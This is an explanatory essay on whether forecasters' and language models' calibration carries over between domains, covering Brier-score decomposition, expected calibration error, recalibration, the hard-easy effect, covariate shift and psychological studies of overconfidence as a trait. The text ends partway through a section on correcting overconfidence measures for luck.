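# Does calibration in one domain predict calibration in another, for humans and models?

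## What is calibration, and what would it mean for it to carry over?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. For questions that already have answers, as in a quiz, it is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers given are right. In the standard example, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 30 percent chance, and about 30 percent of them happen in the long run. Much of the early work was on weather forecasters, who state a chance of rain every day and learn the next day whether it rained. Psychologists have since applied this test to quiz-takers and professionals, and machine-learning researchers apply it to image classifiers and language models.

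DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) point out in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* that a listener can take a well-calibrated forecaster's predictions at face value. Events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. People who rely on a track record usually also assume that a forecaster who is well calibrated in one domain will be well calibrated in the next. A domain is a set of questions that share a subject or a type of task, such as geopolitics, mathematics or AI progress. This assumption combines several different claims, and it might be true of people but false of language models, or the other way round.

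### Calibration, accuracy and resolution

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for 100 yes-or-no events and only ever uses three numbers.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% |

If this forecaster were perfectly calibrated, the last column would equal the first, but the forecasts are too extreme at both ends. Real forecasters can do worse. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes a similar table of 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance was 80 percent or more, it rained half the time.

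If a second forecaster says 50% for all 100 events, and exactly half of them happen, that forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts are useless because they have no resolution, which is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. Medical and machine-learning papers often call this discrimination. The first forecaster has good resolution, since events in the bottom row happened four times as often as events in the top row.

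The usual measure of accuracy mixes calibration and resolution. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 90% forecast costs 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it fails to. Averaged over the table, the first forecaster scores 0.186. The second scores 0.25. So the worse-calibrated of the two is the more accurate, by a fair margin. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors on "rain" and on "no rain", which doubles everything, so some papers report scores on a scale from 0 to 2.)

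The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take the score apart, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let N be the number of forecasts, n the number in a group, p the probability stated in that group, f the frequency with which its events happened, and r the base rate, meaning the frequency over all N events. In the form that Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, uses, with the symbols changed a little:

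Brier score = Σ (n/N)(f − p)² − Σ (n/N)(f − r)² + r(1 − r)

The first sum is calibration error, the squared gap between what the forecaster said and what happened. The second is resolution, which is subtracted because it lowers the score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the events, and Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, stress that it has nothing to do with forecast quality. For the table above, the three terms give 0.008 − 0.072 + 0.250 = 0.186, the same score as before. Meteorologists call the first term "reliability". Psychologists use that word for how closely a person's score would repeat on a similar test, which is the meaning that matters for comparing domains.

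Machine-learning papers mostly use a different summary, the expected calibration error or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n/N) |accuracy − confidence|

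Treating the table's stated probabilities as confidences gives an ECE of 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 10, or 8 percentage points. Because the formula uses absolute values, a model that is ten points overconfident gets the same ECE as one that is ten points underconfident. Current evaluations of language models still derive directly from ECE, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026). A language model's confidence can be a probability it writes in its answer, known as stated confidence, or one that researchers compute from its internal probabilities for each next word or word fragment.

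### Overconfidence and recalibration

Overconfidence is confidence higher than accuracy warrants. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy found that psychologists used the word for three different things. A student who thinks she got five of ten quiz questions right, but got three, has overestimated her score. If she believes she came top of the class when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. If she gives ranges that she is 90% sure contain quantities such as the length of the Nile, and fewer than half of them do, which is about what experiments find, her beliefs are too precise.

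A calibration curve cannot always separate overestimation from overprecision. In the most popular design in this literature, people state their confidence in each answer to a series of two-option questions ("is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?"). Moore and Healy argue that being too sure of an answer in this design is both overestimation and overprecision. So a person who looks overconfident on trivia items and underconfident when ranking herself against others hasn't necessarily changed between domains, because the two tests may measure different things.

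Miscalibration of a regular kind is easy to repair. Recalibration means adjusting probabilities after the fact with a rule fitted to past outcomes, and a common rule is

logit p′ = a + b logit p

where p is the stated probability, p′ the corrected one, and logit p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The number a shifts every forecast up or down. The number b pulls forecasts toward the middle when it is below 1 and pushes them toward the extremes when it is above 1. If a = 0 and b = 1, the forecasts needed no correction of this sort. For the forecaster in the table, a = 0 and b = 0.63 do the job: 90% becomes 80%, 10% becomes 20%, and 50% stays put. The Brier score drops from 0.186 to 0.178, and the 0.008 saved is precisely the calibration error. Platt scaling, which Guo and colleagues describe for neural networks, is a rule of this form.

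No comparable correction exists for resolution. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always enforce calibration, at least in principle, but cannot help a forecaster distinguish cases that the forecasts lump together. Calibration still matters, because a correction fitted to past forecasts in one domain may not work in another. Guo and colleagues assume that the questions used to fit the correction come from the same distribution as the questions it is later applied to, so values of a and b fitted to economics forecasts may only suit economics.

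### Why a forecaster has no single calibration

Someone gives 100 economics predictions an 80% chance each, and 90 come true. The same person gives 100 AI predictions an 80% chance each, and 70 come true.

| Questions | Stated probability | Events that happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on economics | 80% | 90% | 10 points too low |
| 100 on AI | 80% | 70% | 10 points too high |
| All 200 | 80% | 80% | none |

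The pooled record has an ECE of zero, but within each domain the person's confidence is off by ten points. Whether this person is well calibrated therefore depends on which questions are counted. Guo and colleagues formally define calibration in terms of the probability of being right, given a stated confidence. That probability is taken over a joint distribution of questions and answers, so a different distribution can give a different result for the same forecaster.

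The person's ignorance of the difference between the two domains worsens the pooled Brier score but not the pooled calibration. Saying 90% on every economics question and 70% on every AI question would have kept pooled calibration perfect and cut the pooled Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15. In Murphy's terms, that 0.01 improvement is a gain in resolution. Pooling the domains therefore turns the calibration error within each one into missing resolution.

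A correction fitted to the economics record alone would raise 80% forecasts to 90%. Applying it to the AI questions, where 70% of the events happen, would double the error from ten points to twenty.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a statistical model for diagnosing blocked coronary arteries that was poorly calibrated in a new setting. Its developers built it from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its risk estimates were too high overall and too extreme, with a slope (the b of the recalibration formula) of 0.63, where the ideal is 1. The disease was more common in Innsbruck than among the original patients (44 percent against 31 percent), so one would not have guessed from the base rates that the model would overestimate risk there.

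Pooling can hide errors of this size in AI systems too. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a predictor that estimates whether an AI agent will succeed or fail early in its run. After a correction for base rates, the predictor's pooled calibration gaps were about 2 points for success and 4 for failure, but three of the narrower groups of cases were off by 10 to 14 points. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) reports that a model can also be overconfident on one kind of input and underconfident on another while giving both similar confidence scores.

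Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated on every set in a given family. They were concerned with fairness. A lender's predictions can be right on average for a community while giving every member the same low chance of repaying, which hurts those who would have repaid. But they also point out that calibration on every conceivable subgroup would require essentially perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. Similarly, if we divide economics into small enough pieces, everyone is miscalibrated on some of them. Whether calibration carries over is only an interesting question for domains about as broad as the ones people usually have in mind, such as elections and AI.

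Murphy's formula is also harder to interpret for mixed question sets, because it uses a base rate. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, observe that a base rate makes sense for rainy days but hardly for a list that runs from stock prices to epidemics, where which outcome counts as "yes" is arbitrary. Suppose we take the 200 forecasts above and reword half the questions in each domain as their opposites ("will inflation stay below 3%?" for "will inflation reach 3%?"). The forecaster's beliefs and the Brier score of 0.16 stay the same, but the forecasts are now half 80% and half 20%, the base rate is 50%, and resolution has risen from zero to 0.09. A difference in resolution between two domains can therefore result from how the organisers phrased their questions, and in less tidy cases a difference in calibration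 can too.

### Three things that "carrying over" can mean

Transfer of standing means that people or models that are better calibrated than others in one domain are also better calibrated than others in a second domain. Transfer of level means that the same person or model has about the same calibration error in both domains. Transfer of training means that practice, feedback or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on chosen examples) in one domain improves calibration in another.

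One of these claims can be true while another is false. Here are three invented forecasters, their calibration errors in percentage points, and two ways their AI forecasts might turn out.

| Forecaster | Economics | AI, first outcome | AI, second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Sam | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Tomas | 6 | 16 | 5 |

In the first outcome standing transfers perfectly and level doesn't transfer at all. An organisation that hired Ruth on the strength of her economics record would have the best of the three, and would still go wrong if it took her numbers at face value. The second outcome is the reverse. Everyone's error stays within two points of where it was, so a reader can trust any of the three about equally, but the economics ranking is no help in choosing among them. (With short records, chance alone could shuffle gaps this small.)

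Whether training transfers is a separate question from whether rankings do. Suppose all three take a course with feedback on economics questions, and their economics errors halve while their AI errors stay at 14, 15 and 16. Their ranking in economics still predicts their ranking in AI, but the improvement from training hasn't carried over. The reverse could also happen if the course taught a general habit, like staying away from 99%, that helped everyone by a similar amount in every domain, while the ranking in one domain still didn't predict the ranking in the other.

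The claims need different evidence. Testing whether forecasters keep their standing relative to one another requires many forecasters, each tested in both domains, and the result is usually reported as a correlation. Whether the level of calibration carries over can be checked on a single forecaster or model. Testing whether the effect of training carries over requires a comparison with people or models that did not get the training, because scores can improve on a second test for other reasons.

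A forecaster can have the same level of calibration error in two domains but err in opposite directions. The 80% forecaster has an ECE of ten points in both economics and AI, so by the usual measure the level carried over exactly. But that person is underconfident in economics and overconfident in AI. Anyone who wants to correct a forecast mostly needs to know the direction of the error, which a study that reports only ECE doesn't provide.

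Much of the research that people cite on this question measures accuracy, often as a Brier score, rather than calibration. Someone can have the best Brier score in two domains purely through resolution, by knowing more or reading more carefully, while being miscalibrated in a different way in each. Raw Brier scores also depend on the questions. The forecaster who always says 80% scores 0.10 on economics, where 90% of the events happen, and 0.22 on AI, where 70% do (lower is better). Calibration error is 0.01 and resolution is zero in both domains, so the whole difference comes from the uncertainty term, which is larger when the share of events that happen is closer to 50%. Evidence on accuracy still helps in deciding whom to listen to, but unless the score is broken down into these terms, it can't show whether a stated 80% will mean 80% in the new domain.

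Many of the questions people most want answered about AI, such as when it will do most jobs or how likely a catastrophe is, will resolve years from now or only once, so nobody has a long record on them. Forecasters and language models do have records in other domains. Some forecasters, called "superforecasters", were among the most accurate in tournaments mostly about geopolitics, and language models have been scored on quizzes and benchmarks. If a panel of superforecasters gives some AI disaster a 10% chance, we need to know whether events they rate at 10% in this domain happen 3% of the time or 25%. We can infer that from their record on elections and wars only if their level of calibration, including the direction of any error, carries over to questions about AI.

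## Why might calibration fail to carry over, or only seem to?

The simplest reason a good record might not carry over is that the new questions are harder or easier than the old ones. A person who always gives 75% confidence is underconfident by 10 points on a set of questions where they get 85% right, and overconfident by 15 points on a set where they get 60% right.

### Difficulty

Most people lower their confidence on harder questions, but by too little. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) describe 16 experiments that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in 1977, using questions with two options. The share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. In one of the hardest tasks, people judged whether children in Europe or in Asia had made each of 12 drawings. They were right 53% of the time, close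 to chance, and Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, reports average confidence of 68%.

People are overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. With two-option questions, the switch happens at about 75% correct. According to Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, the effect appears across topics, levels of expertise and ways of asking for the probability. They tried to weaken it by having 175 people sort 50 questions into piles by how sure they felt before giving each pile a probability. This made almost no difference. Average confidence was 72% and accuracy 60%, compared with 74% and 62% for people who wrote down a probability for each question.

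Lichtenstein and colleagues gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both, and their calibration was no better on psychology, although they had presumably thought much more about the limits of their knowledge there. The experiment covers only one group and one pair of subjects, and its calibration curves pool everyone's answers, so individuals may well have differed. But it is the most direct evidence on whether the subject itself matters, and it suggests that some apparent differences between domains are only differences in difficulty.

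### Is the hard-easy effect an artefact?

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, suggested that random error may produce much of the overconfidence and underconfidence people show. Suppose people's feeling of confidence is perfectly calibrated, but they make random errors when they turn it into a number. Some answers marked 100% will have felt like 90%, so fewer than 100% of them will be right. Some marked 50% will have felt like 60%, so more than half of them will be right. The calibration curve will be too flat even though the underlying judgement has no bias.

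Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, add two further problems. First, on a confidence scale from 50% to 100%, people who get half the answers right can only be overconfident if they err on average, and people who get them all right can only be underconfident. Second, overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of right answers, so a lucky run raises accuracy and lowers overconfidence by the same amount. In their example, four tests are equally difficult, with true accuracy and confidence both at 75%, but by luck the observed accuracies are 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The tests that look easy then show underconfidence of 5 points and those that look hard show overconfidence of 5 points, a hard-easy effect produced entirely by chance.

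The argument becomes general in Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*. Write d for the share of right answers on a test and f for average confidence. Then across tests

Cov(d, f − d) = Cov(d, f) − Var(d)

A hard-easy effect is guaranteed to appear whenever accuracy varies more from test to test than confidence does. Merkle shows that this happens in almost all realistic experiments, even for judges who are perfectly calibrated on every question. So we learn little about a person by finding the effect in their answers.

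In 17 data sets from their own laboratory, Juslin and colleagues found that each 10-point drop in accuracy went with 6.3 points more overconfidence. After they corrected for the ends of the scale and for the arithmetical link between accuracy and overconfidence, the figure fell to 2 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. But the 95% interval runs up to 4.7 points, and they warn that errors may accumulate when corrections are combined.

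They also found that the way experimenters choose questions matters. They reviewed 130 sets of results and grouped them by whether the experimenters had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world.

| Choice of questions | Sets of results | Average confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random from a population | 35 | 73% | 72% | 1 point |
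| Other | 95 | 73% | 64% | 9 points |

People were equally confident whether or not the questions were randomly selected, but they got fewer right when the questions weren't. Juslin and colleagues' explanation is that quiz-setters like surprising facts, such as New York being further south than Rome, and rules of thumb that usually work fail more often on such questions. Difficulty doesn't explain all of the difference in overconfidence. Among hard sets matched at 65% right, overconfidence was 5 percentage points with random selection and 10 without.

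Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, defended the finding of overconfidence against both the psychological and the statistical objections. Juslin and colleagues count this paper among several studies that found overconfidence on difficult questions, and reply that the artefacts predict overconfidence on such questions anyway. They argue that overconfidence on representative questions that people mostly get right would settle the matter, but they could not find a single study with that result.

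These artefacts have different consequences for someone relying on a track record. Luck in short tests creates an illusion that longer tests remove. Noise in the stated numbers has real consequences for the listener, because events marked 100% do sometimes fail to happen, whatever the speaker privately felt. Luck also seems unlikely to account for most of the range in the 16 experiments, which ran from guesswork to near-mastery. A listener should expect someone's stated 80% to be less reliable in a domain where that person gets much less right, even if psychologists disagree about why.

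### Feedback

Domains also differ in how soon people learn that they were wrong. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but someone who forecasts a treaty's effects over twenty years gets no comparable feedback. Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated people psychologists have tested, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that years of daily practice explain this. Plous notes that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence.

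*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a theoretical reason to expect feedback to matter. Forecasters who know how all the earlier events turned out before they make each new forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, forecasters who regard a set of events as interchangeable should expect to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent.

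Suppose an economist gives each of ten countries a 30% chance of recession next year, because there is a 30% chance of a global crisis that would put them all in recession. The economist expects either ten recessions or none, not three. If the results came in one country at a time, the economist would raise the other nine forecasts after the first recession. But when all ten results come in together, the forecasts will look badly calibrated either way, even if the reasoning behind them was sound.

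Feedback doesn't always improve calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an expert who predicted attendance at 175 films or double features in two local cinemas over more than a year, and learned the outcomes throughout. The ranges that should have contained half of the true figures contained 37%, and the only sign of improvement came in the first few days.

People may also learn a correction from feedback that is wrong for the next domain. In typical quiz results that Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite, answers given a 90% chance are right about 75% of the time. Someone who hears this can fix the problem by saying 75% instead of 90%. Fischhoff and colleagues point out that this mechanical reduction works only if the later questions are as difficult as the earlier ones, and that training on a hard task might produce exaggerated underconfidence on an easy one. They are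 somewhat reassured by an earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in which training carried over modestly to some other tasks.

### When the mix of questions changes

Even when difficulty and feedback are equal, a forecaster can lose calibration because the new domain contains the same kinds of question in different proportions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 candidates a 70% chance of winning an election. Fifty are popular incumbents with a 90% chance, and fifty are in close races with a 50% chance. About 70 of the 100 win, so the forecaster looks well calibrated. In the next country, only 20 of the 100 candidates are popular incumbents, and the other 80 are in close races. The forecaster says 70% again, but the expected number of winners is 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 58.

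Let x stand for the features of a question, p(x) for the stated probability and q(x) for the actual chance that the event happens. A forecaster is right case by case if p(x) = q(x) for every x. Calibration requires only that q(x) average v across all the questions where the forecaster says v. The election forecaster is calibrated in the first country even though every forecast there is off by 20 points.

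Machine-learning researchers use the term covariate shift for a change in the mix of cases that leaves the chances for each case alone. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, write it as

P_T(x) ≠ P_S(x), but P_T(y | x) = P_S(y | x)

where S is the old domain (the source), T the new one (the target) and y the outcome. Let w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x), which is how much more common a case is in the new domain than in the old. If the forecaster was calibrated in the old domain, then events given probability v will happen in the new one with frequency

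v + Cov(w, q | p = v) / E(w | p = v)

with the covariance and the average E taken over the old domain. If the forecaster is right case by case, q is the same for every question at that level, the covariance is zero, and calibration survives any new mix. If the forecaster is only right on average, calibration survives only when the cases that become more common are no more and no less likely to come true than the others at the same stated probability. In the election example w is 0.4 for the incumbents and 1.6 for the close races, the covariance is −0.12, and 70% becomes 58%. The quiz-setters' taste for surprising facts works in much the same way, since it raises the share of questions on which a usually sound rule of thumb gives the wrong answer.

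Multicalibration, the stricter standard from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, is a middle way between being right on average and being right case by case. In its weighted form, it requires that for every function h in some chosen family,

E[h(x)(y − v) | p(x) = v] = 0

Ordinary calibration is the case where the family contains only h = 1. If the family also contains w, a predictor that meets the condition is calibrated in the new domain too, because weighting the old cases by w turns them into the new mix. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) cites proofs along these lines. For the predictor to stay multicalibrated, and not merely calibrated, multiplying any member of the family by w must give another member. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) has a version that only requires the family to contain a good approximation of w. These demands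 are not out of reach for a machine, since Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that for any collection of large subsets there is a predictor that is approximately calibrated on all of them and only slightly more complex than the description of the subsets.

The equivalent for a human forecaster would be a record broken down by type of question. If the election forecaster's record showed incumbents and close races separately, readers could see that 70% was wrong for both and work out what to expect from a different mix of the two.

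Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, start from several known domains instead of subgroups within one. They call a classifier calibrated on a set of domains if, in each domain e separately,

E[y | f(x) = α, e] = α

for every probability α that the classifier f gives there. They imagine a diagnostic model that gives some patients a 90% chance of being ill. In one hospital 85% of those patients are ill and in another 95%. The pooled figure may be perfect, but the disagreement suggests that the model relies on something whose meaning varies between hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

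If a classifier is calibrated in each of several domains, it is also calibrated on any mixture of them. Extending this to other domains takes stronger assumptions. For linear classifiers and normally distributed features, Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated on more than twice as many domains as there are unstable features must ignore those features, except in rare cases. It is then also calibrated in unseen domains of the same family. They have no such proof for real data, but training or adjusting models to be calibrated across several domains improved performance on unseen ones in four benchmark datasets.

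So a record of good calibration in five separate subjects is better evidence about a sixth than an equally long and good record in one. How much better depends on whether the sixth resembles the others. Gong and colleagues derive a bound on how far a correction fitted in one domain can go wrong in another, and it grows with the variance of w. If the new domain contains cases that never occur in the old one, w has no finite value for them, and the bound is useless. Wald and colleagues assume that the domain has no direct effect on the outcome. That assumption would fail if announced deadlines slipped 80% of the time in construction and 40% of the time in publishing, for projects that look alike on every feature a forecaster considers. Perfect calibration on construction would not show whether the forecaster knows about this difference.

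### Short records

A difference in measured calibration between domains may also be entirely noise. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the events are independent, the share of n events forecast at probability p that happen has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 25 forecasts at 80%, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/25) = 0.08, or 8 points, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see 72% or 88% of the events happen. With 25 such forecasts in each of two domains, the difference between them has a standard error of about 11 points. Reducing the standard error in one domain to 2 points takes 400 forecasts, all at 80%.

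Noise can also make poorly calibrated forecasters look well calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated an assessor who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. In their preliminary results, she had as much as a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test.

The standard error is larger when events depend on one another, as with the ten recessions. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error for 25 forecasts rises from 8 points to about 15.

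Expected calibration error (ECE) is also biased upward, especially on small sets of questions. Because it averages absolute gaps, errors above and below the right value can't cancel, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster with a finite record will almost always score above zero. If a perfectly calibrated model spreads its probabilities evenly over ten bins, its ECE will be about 1 point on 10,000 questions. On 200 questions it will be about 7 points, because each bin holds only 20 answers and the share that are right differs by chance from the true figure. So if a benchmark has 10,000 mathematics questions and 200 law questions, a model can appear far worse calibrated in law when there is no difference. Using more bins increases the bias because each bin holds fewer answers. A fair comparison needs equal numbers of questions, or an estimate of the score that a perfectly calibrated model would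 get on each set.

### Correlations that come out too low or too high

When researchers test for transfer of standing by correlating people's scores in two domains, noise in either set of scores pulls the correlation towards zero. The standard formula for this is

observed r = true r × √(reliability in domain 1 × reliability in domain 2)

where reliability is the correlation between scores on two similar tests. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. Even a perfect true correlation would show up as only 0.45. A weak correlation between two short tests is thus poor evidence that standing fails to carry over.

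Researchers can divide 0.27 by 0.45 to recover the 0.6, but the division magnifies the uncertainty too. With 50 people, an observed correlation of 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.13, so the corrected value is 0.6 give or take 0.3, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. This correction also assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. If people take both tests in one sitting and some of them are tired or careless, the errors will be related and the correlation may come out too high.

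People's habits in using numbers are a more troublesome source of inflated correlations. For example, two hypothetical people might each give their own fixed probability to every answer, whatever the question.

| Person | Always says | Easy domain, 85% right | Hard domain, 65% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85% | 0 | 20 points overconfident |
| Ben | 65% | 20 points underconfident | 0 |

Overconfidence scores can correlate across domains just because some people prefer high numbers and others low ones. For example, Ana's overconfidence score is 20 points higher than Ben's in both domains, but neither has any idea which of their answers are right, so they have no resolution in either domain. With a few dozen people like them, the correlation between domains would be perfect. This wouldn't show that calibration is a general trait, because Ana is better calibrated than Ben on easy questions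 and worse on hard ones.

Such a preference is still useful to know, because a listener who has seen Ana's record can discount her confidence when the questions get hard. But people usually credit a well-calibrated forecaster with a different ability, that of saying 85% or 65% depending on which is warranted. To distinguish the two, a study has to report confidence and accuracy separately in each domain and check whether each person's confidence changes with their accuracy.

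## Are some people better calibrated whatever the subject?

Psychologists have looked for generally well-calibrated people by giving the same participants two or more unrelated tasks and correlating their errors. People who are more overconfident than others on one task tend to be more overconfident on another, but the correlations range from about zero to 0.7. These correlations arise largely because some people are more confident than others about everything, whether or not they know more.

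### Quizzes, witnesses and word tests

Jurors rely heavily on a witness's confidence, although confidence is only weakly related to accuracy. In *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) investigated whether a general-knowledge quiz could show which witnesses are overconfident. Two assistants spoke to a psychology class for about 25 minutes and handed out 46 general-knowledge questions, such as which animal ambergris comes from. Two to seven days later, 117 of the students answered 46 questions about the visitors, such as the colour of the speaker's shirt. Every question had four options, and the students rated their confidence in each answer from 25% (a guess) to 100%.

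Students' overconfidence on the quiz correlated at 0.34 with their overconfidence about the visitors. In a second experiment, 96 students watched a film clip instead, and the correlation was 0.17. Bornstein and Zickafoose suggest giving witnesses a quiz before relying on their confidence, but they note that overconfidence on the quiz would account for at most 12% of the variation in witnesses' overconfidence.

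In *Stability and variability in the realism of confidence judgments over time*, Jonsson and Allwood (2003) found more consistency. They gave 79 Swedish 18-year-old students a vocabulary test and a test of logical and spatial problems, both from the Swedish university entrance exam. Each student took three versions of each test, two weeks apart, answering 90 vocabulary questions and 60 logical and spatial ones in total. This table shows how strongly the students' scores correlated between the two subjects.

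| Measure | Bornstein and Zickafoose, visitors | Bornstein and Zickafoose, film | Jonsson and Allwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Share of right answers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Overconfidence | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Calibration error (squared) | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Resolution | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

Every correlation is positive, which supports the idea that people's relative standing in one domain carries over to others. But with about 100 people, the standard error is around 0.1, so the true values behind the smallest correlations in the first two columns might be close to zero.

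The Swedish figures are higher partly because the tests were longer, which left less room for luck. Correcting for the remaining noise, estimated from the differences between sessions, would raise the correlation to roughly 0.9 for overconfidence, 0.7 for calibration error and 0.6 for resolution. These estimates are probably too high, because the students took both tests in the same sittings and a bad day would have affected both. Ability may also have contributed to the correlations. Students who did well on one test usually did well on the other, so if the weaker students didn't lower their confidence enough, they would look overconfident on both.

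Other early results vary just as much. *Is overconfidence an individual difference?* (Li, Hale and Moore, 2025) reviews several of them. Klayman et al. (1999) found correlations of about 0.5 between people's overestimation on different tests, one of which asked about life expectancy around the world. West and Stanovich (1997) compared a general-knowledge test with a game in which people slid pennies into a target zone, and found correlations between 0.07 and 0.24. The first study's correlations may be higher because two quizzes have more in common than a quiz and a penny game, but the studies also differ in other ways.

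Some of the early work is about confidence rather than calibration. Li and colleagues cite Pallier and colleagues (2002) and Stankov and Crawford (1996) as evidence that a person's confidence is stable, and describe the evidence on overconfidence as less consistent. Jonsson and Allwood report that when Stankov and Crawford retested people on six tests after a week, overconfidence was the only measure with satisfactory reliability. Calibration error and resolution were not consistent enough from one week to the next even on the same kind of test, so there is little reason to expect them to carry over to a different kind.

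### Baseball, puzzles and body weights

Li and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether overconfidence is a trait. They recruited 381 baseball fans online, because people in a pilot survey thought sports predictions were the most likely to reveal stable overconfidence. The fans predicted the winners of ten games, attempted ten hard visual puzzles (Raven's matrices) and guessed the weights of ten people from photographs, with guesses within ten pounds counted as right. After each task they estimated their own score and the average score of all participants. They also used eleven sliders to estimate the percentage of participants who got each score from 0 to 10.

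Averaged over the three pairs of tasks, the correlation was 0.12 for overestimation, 0.10 for overplacement and 0.68 for overprecision. Overestimation on baseball correlated with overestimation on the puzzles (0.22) and on the weights (0.15), but overestimation on the puzzles did not correlate with overestimation on the weights (−0.01).

The 0.68 shows that people are consistent in how they express uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether anyone's uncertainty suits what they know. Li and colleagues conclude that overprecision is the form of overconfidence that behaves most like a trait, but their measure of it is unusual. They took the actual variance of everyone's scores and subtracted the variance of the distribution that each person had drawn with the sliders. The actual variance is the same for all participants, so people can differ only in how widely they spread the percentages. Someone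 who spreads them widely for baseball also tends to do so for weights. On average the distributions were too wide on all three tasks, which is the opposite of overprecision.

Ten months later, 138 of the fans repeated the tasks, with new baseball games but the same puzzles and photographs. The correlations between tasks were similar (0.15, 0.19 and 0.65). Each measure of overconfidence correlated with itself ten months earlier, but only at 0.17 to 0.46. In another study, 135 football fans predicted games twice, a week apart. The correlations between the two sessions were 0.29 for overestimation, 0.21 for overplacement and 0.49 for overprecision, whereas standard personality scales have a retest correlation of about 0.9 over a week.

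A stable trait does not easily explain the overprecision figures. People's distributions were more alike on different tasks in one sitting (0.68) than on the same task a week apart (0.49). Part of the 0.68 must therefore come from the sitting itself, perhaps because people set each group of eleven sliders the way they had just set the last.

Different measures of a person's certainty also agreed only weakly. Li and colleagues had 242 people identify blurred images and estimate their own scores. Participants then reported their certainty about that estimate in four ways: they rated it from 1 to 7, bet up to a dollar on being within one point, gave a range they were 90% sure of, and set sliders for their own score. The average correlation between these measures was 0.11, compared with 0.46 in a simulation of people who held a definite probability distribution and reported it with similar noise.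 Twenty-seven researchers and others at a conference on predicting social science results had also expected higher correlations.

Among 163 basketball fans predicting the first game of the 2023 NBA finals, the same four measures correlated at 0.20 on average, but people who bet more did not give narrower ranges. Most people apparently don't have a definite distribution in mind and improvise an answer to each question. So a good record on yes-or-no probabilities may be only weak evidence that the same person's 90% ranges can be trusted, even within a single subject.

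### Should accuracy be subtracted?

Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, think that the usual measures hide a real trait. If a person's actual score is mostly luck, subtracting it from the estimated score adds noise. Let c₁ and c₂ be a person's estimated scores on two tasks, and a₁ and a₂ the actual ones. If the actual scores are pure luck, the correlation in overestimation is

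Cov(c₁, c₂) / √[(Var c₁ + Var a₁)(Var c₂ + Var a₂)]

Luck increases the variance of people's calibration scores in each domain but not the covariance between domains, so it lowers the correlation. When luck varies as much as confidence does, it halves the correlation.

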